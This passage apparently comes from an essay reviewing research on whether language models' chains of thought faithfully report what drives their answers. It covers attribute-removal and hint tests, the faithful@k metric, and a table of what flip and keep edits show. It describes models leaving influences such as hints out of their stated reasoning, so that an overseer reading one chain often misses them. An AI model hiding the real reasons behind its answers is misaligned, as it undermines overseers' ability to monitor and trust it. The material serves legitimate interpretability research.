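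They then removed one attribute from each record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled 1,000 chains with it and 1,000 without. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis in 50 percent of runs with the attribute and 40 percent without it. If the attribute hadn't mattered in any run, we would expect at most 40 percent in both cases, so it must have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or

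(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20 percent

By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" at least 24 percent. The chains almost never presented either as a reason. These averages include only cases where removing the attribute lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't describe a typical attribute.

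To find out how the influence reached the answer, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the attribute and added it only when the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence seems to have come from changes in the chain itself. The models they tested had at most 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless. They suggest that a chain may reveal an influence more reliably when the model has to spend many consecutive tokens working on it, but they haven't tested this.

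### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer without further checks, though it remains useful for communication. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret models.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the case against these explanations relies too heavily on unmentioned hints. They argue that any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network, so an omission may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. In their main experiments, the hint test labelled at least 80 percent of chains unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced each of those chains with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, and 60 percent of the time in one. Unlearning individual steps changed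 the answer at least half of the time for one model, although controls by Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that damage to the weights could explain part of this effect.

These results show that many of the chains affected the answer, but those chains could still have left out a reason for it. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can affect the answer and be incomplete. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "faithful" should include completeness. Passing an editing test doesn't make up for failing to mention a hint.

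Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether models ever mentioned the hint. From these they estimated the chance that at least one of k chains that led to the hinted answer would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, and m is the number of those that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, more samples hardly helped any of the three.

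A model can score near 0.9 even if it rarely mentions the hint in any single chain. If each chain has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. An overseer who reads one chain would see no mention of it 87 percent of the time. The score does show that the model can report the hint, so sampling several chains is a sensible check when we suspect that an explanation leaves out a reason.

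The forum essay adds that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, and that reading a chain compares well with other ways of interpreting a model. Those methods have a similar problem, because other parts of the network can compensate when researchers alter one part. According to the essay, unfaithful chains are likely mainly where training discourages models from revealing their reasoning.

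This is a good argument for reading chains of thought, but a weaker one for relying on what they don't mention. Neither a flip cost nor a keep edit distinguishes an undisclosed influence that may be medically reasonable, such as a patient's sex, from one that is not, such as copying the answer key.

### "What holds for the scorer holds for the model that wrote the explanation"

Explanations often affect different models in similar ways. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took reasoning chains written by one model, had another model remove any explicit statements of the answer, and gave the chains to other models. They used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On medical calculations, sharing a chain raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, though the models sometimes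 agreed on a wrong answer.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) provides some further support, reporting that models detect edits to their own chains no better than edits to other models' chains, and often no better than chance. This suggests that a model might respond to edits in the same way whether the chain is its own or another model's. Equal detection doesn't guarantee an equal response, though, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found almost no correlation between detecting foreign text and resisting it.

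Even at 66 percent agreement, two models that read the same unedited chain gave different answers about a third of the time in the medical experiment. The effect on accuracy also varied. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45 percent of the problems with an empty chain but only 24 percent with a chain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenThinker-7B improved from 18 to 44 percent when it received GPT-OSS's chain. If unedited text affects two models so differently, the same small edit may flip one model's answer but not the other's.

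Suppose an explanation states that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn and gives both heights, and we change Mont Blanc's height to 4,000 metres. A scorer with little information about the Alps may now answer "the Matterhorn", while the model that wrote the explanation may still answer "Mont Blanc". We can then learn little about the writer from the scorer's flip cost.

We should also not apply a result to the writer in these cases:

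- The writer answered before explaining.
- The scorer's prompt leaves out something the writer saw, such as a hint. Removing the hint also removes its direct effect, so the answer may look more dependent on the text than it was.
- The scorer has to answer at once, while the writer could have continued and corrected the edit.

We have good evidence that a model's answer can depend on the edited words if the model that wrote the explanation also does the scoring with its original prompt, the explanation came before the answer, and free continuations confirm the flip.

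### What each result supports

The claims in this table apply to the scorer. They assume that each flip has passed the paraphrase baseline and that we have checked the answer to the question without the explanation.

| Smallest flip found | Keep edits | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Deleting the whole explanation changes the answer | The scorer needs an explanation to give this answer, and the edited words can change it. |
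| Small | The answer survives deleting the whole explanation | The scorer can answer without the explanation, but a conflicting one can change its answer. |
| Small, but only when we edit the stated answer | The answer survives the edits we tried to the other steps | The scorer follows the stated answer more than the steps. |
| Large | Deleting the whole explanation changes the answer | The scorer needs an explanation, and this one may support the answer in several places. |
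| None | The answer survives deleting the whole explanation | We found no evidence that the answer depends on the explanation. |
| Any size | The answer survives deleting all but a few sentences, but not deleting those too | The remaining sentences are sufficient. The deleted ones may still have helped the model write them. |
| Zero | Some edits restore the original answer | The unedited explanation doesn't lead this scorer to the original answer. |
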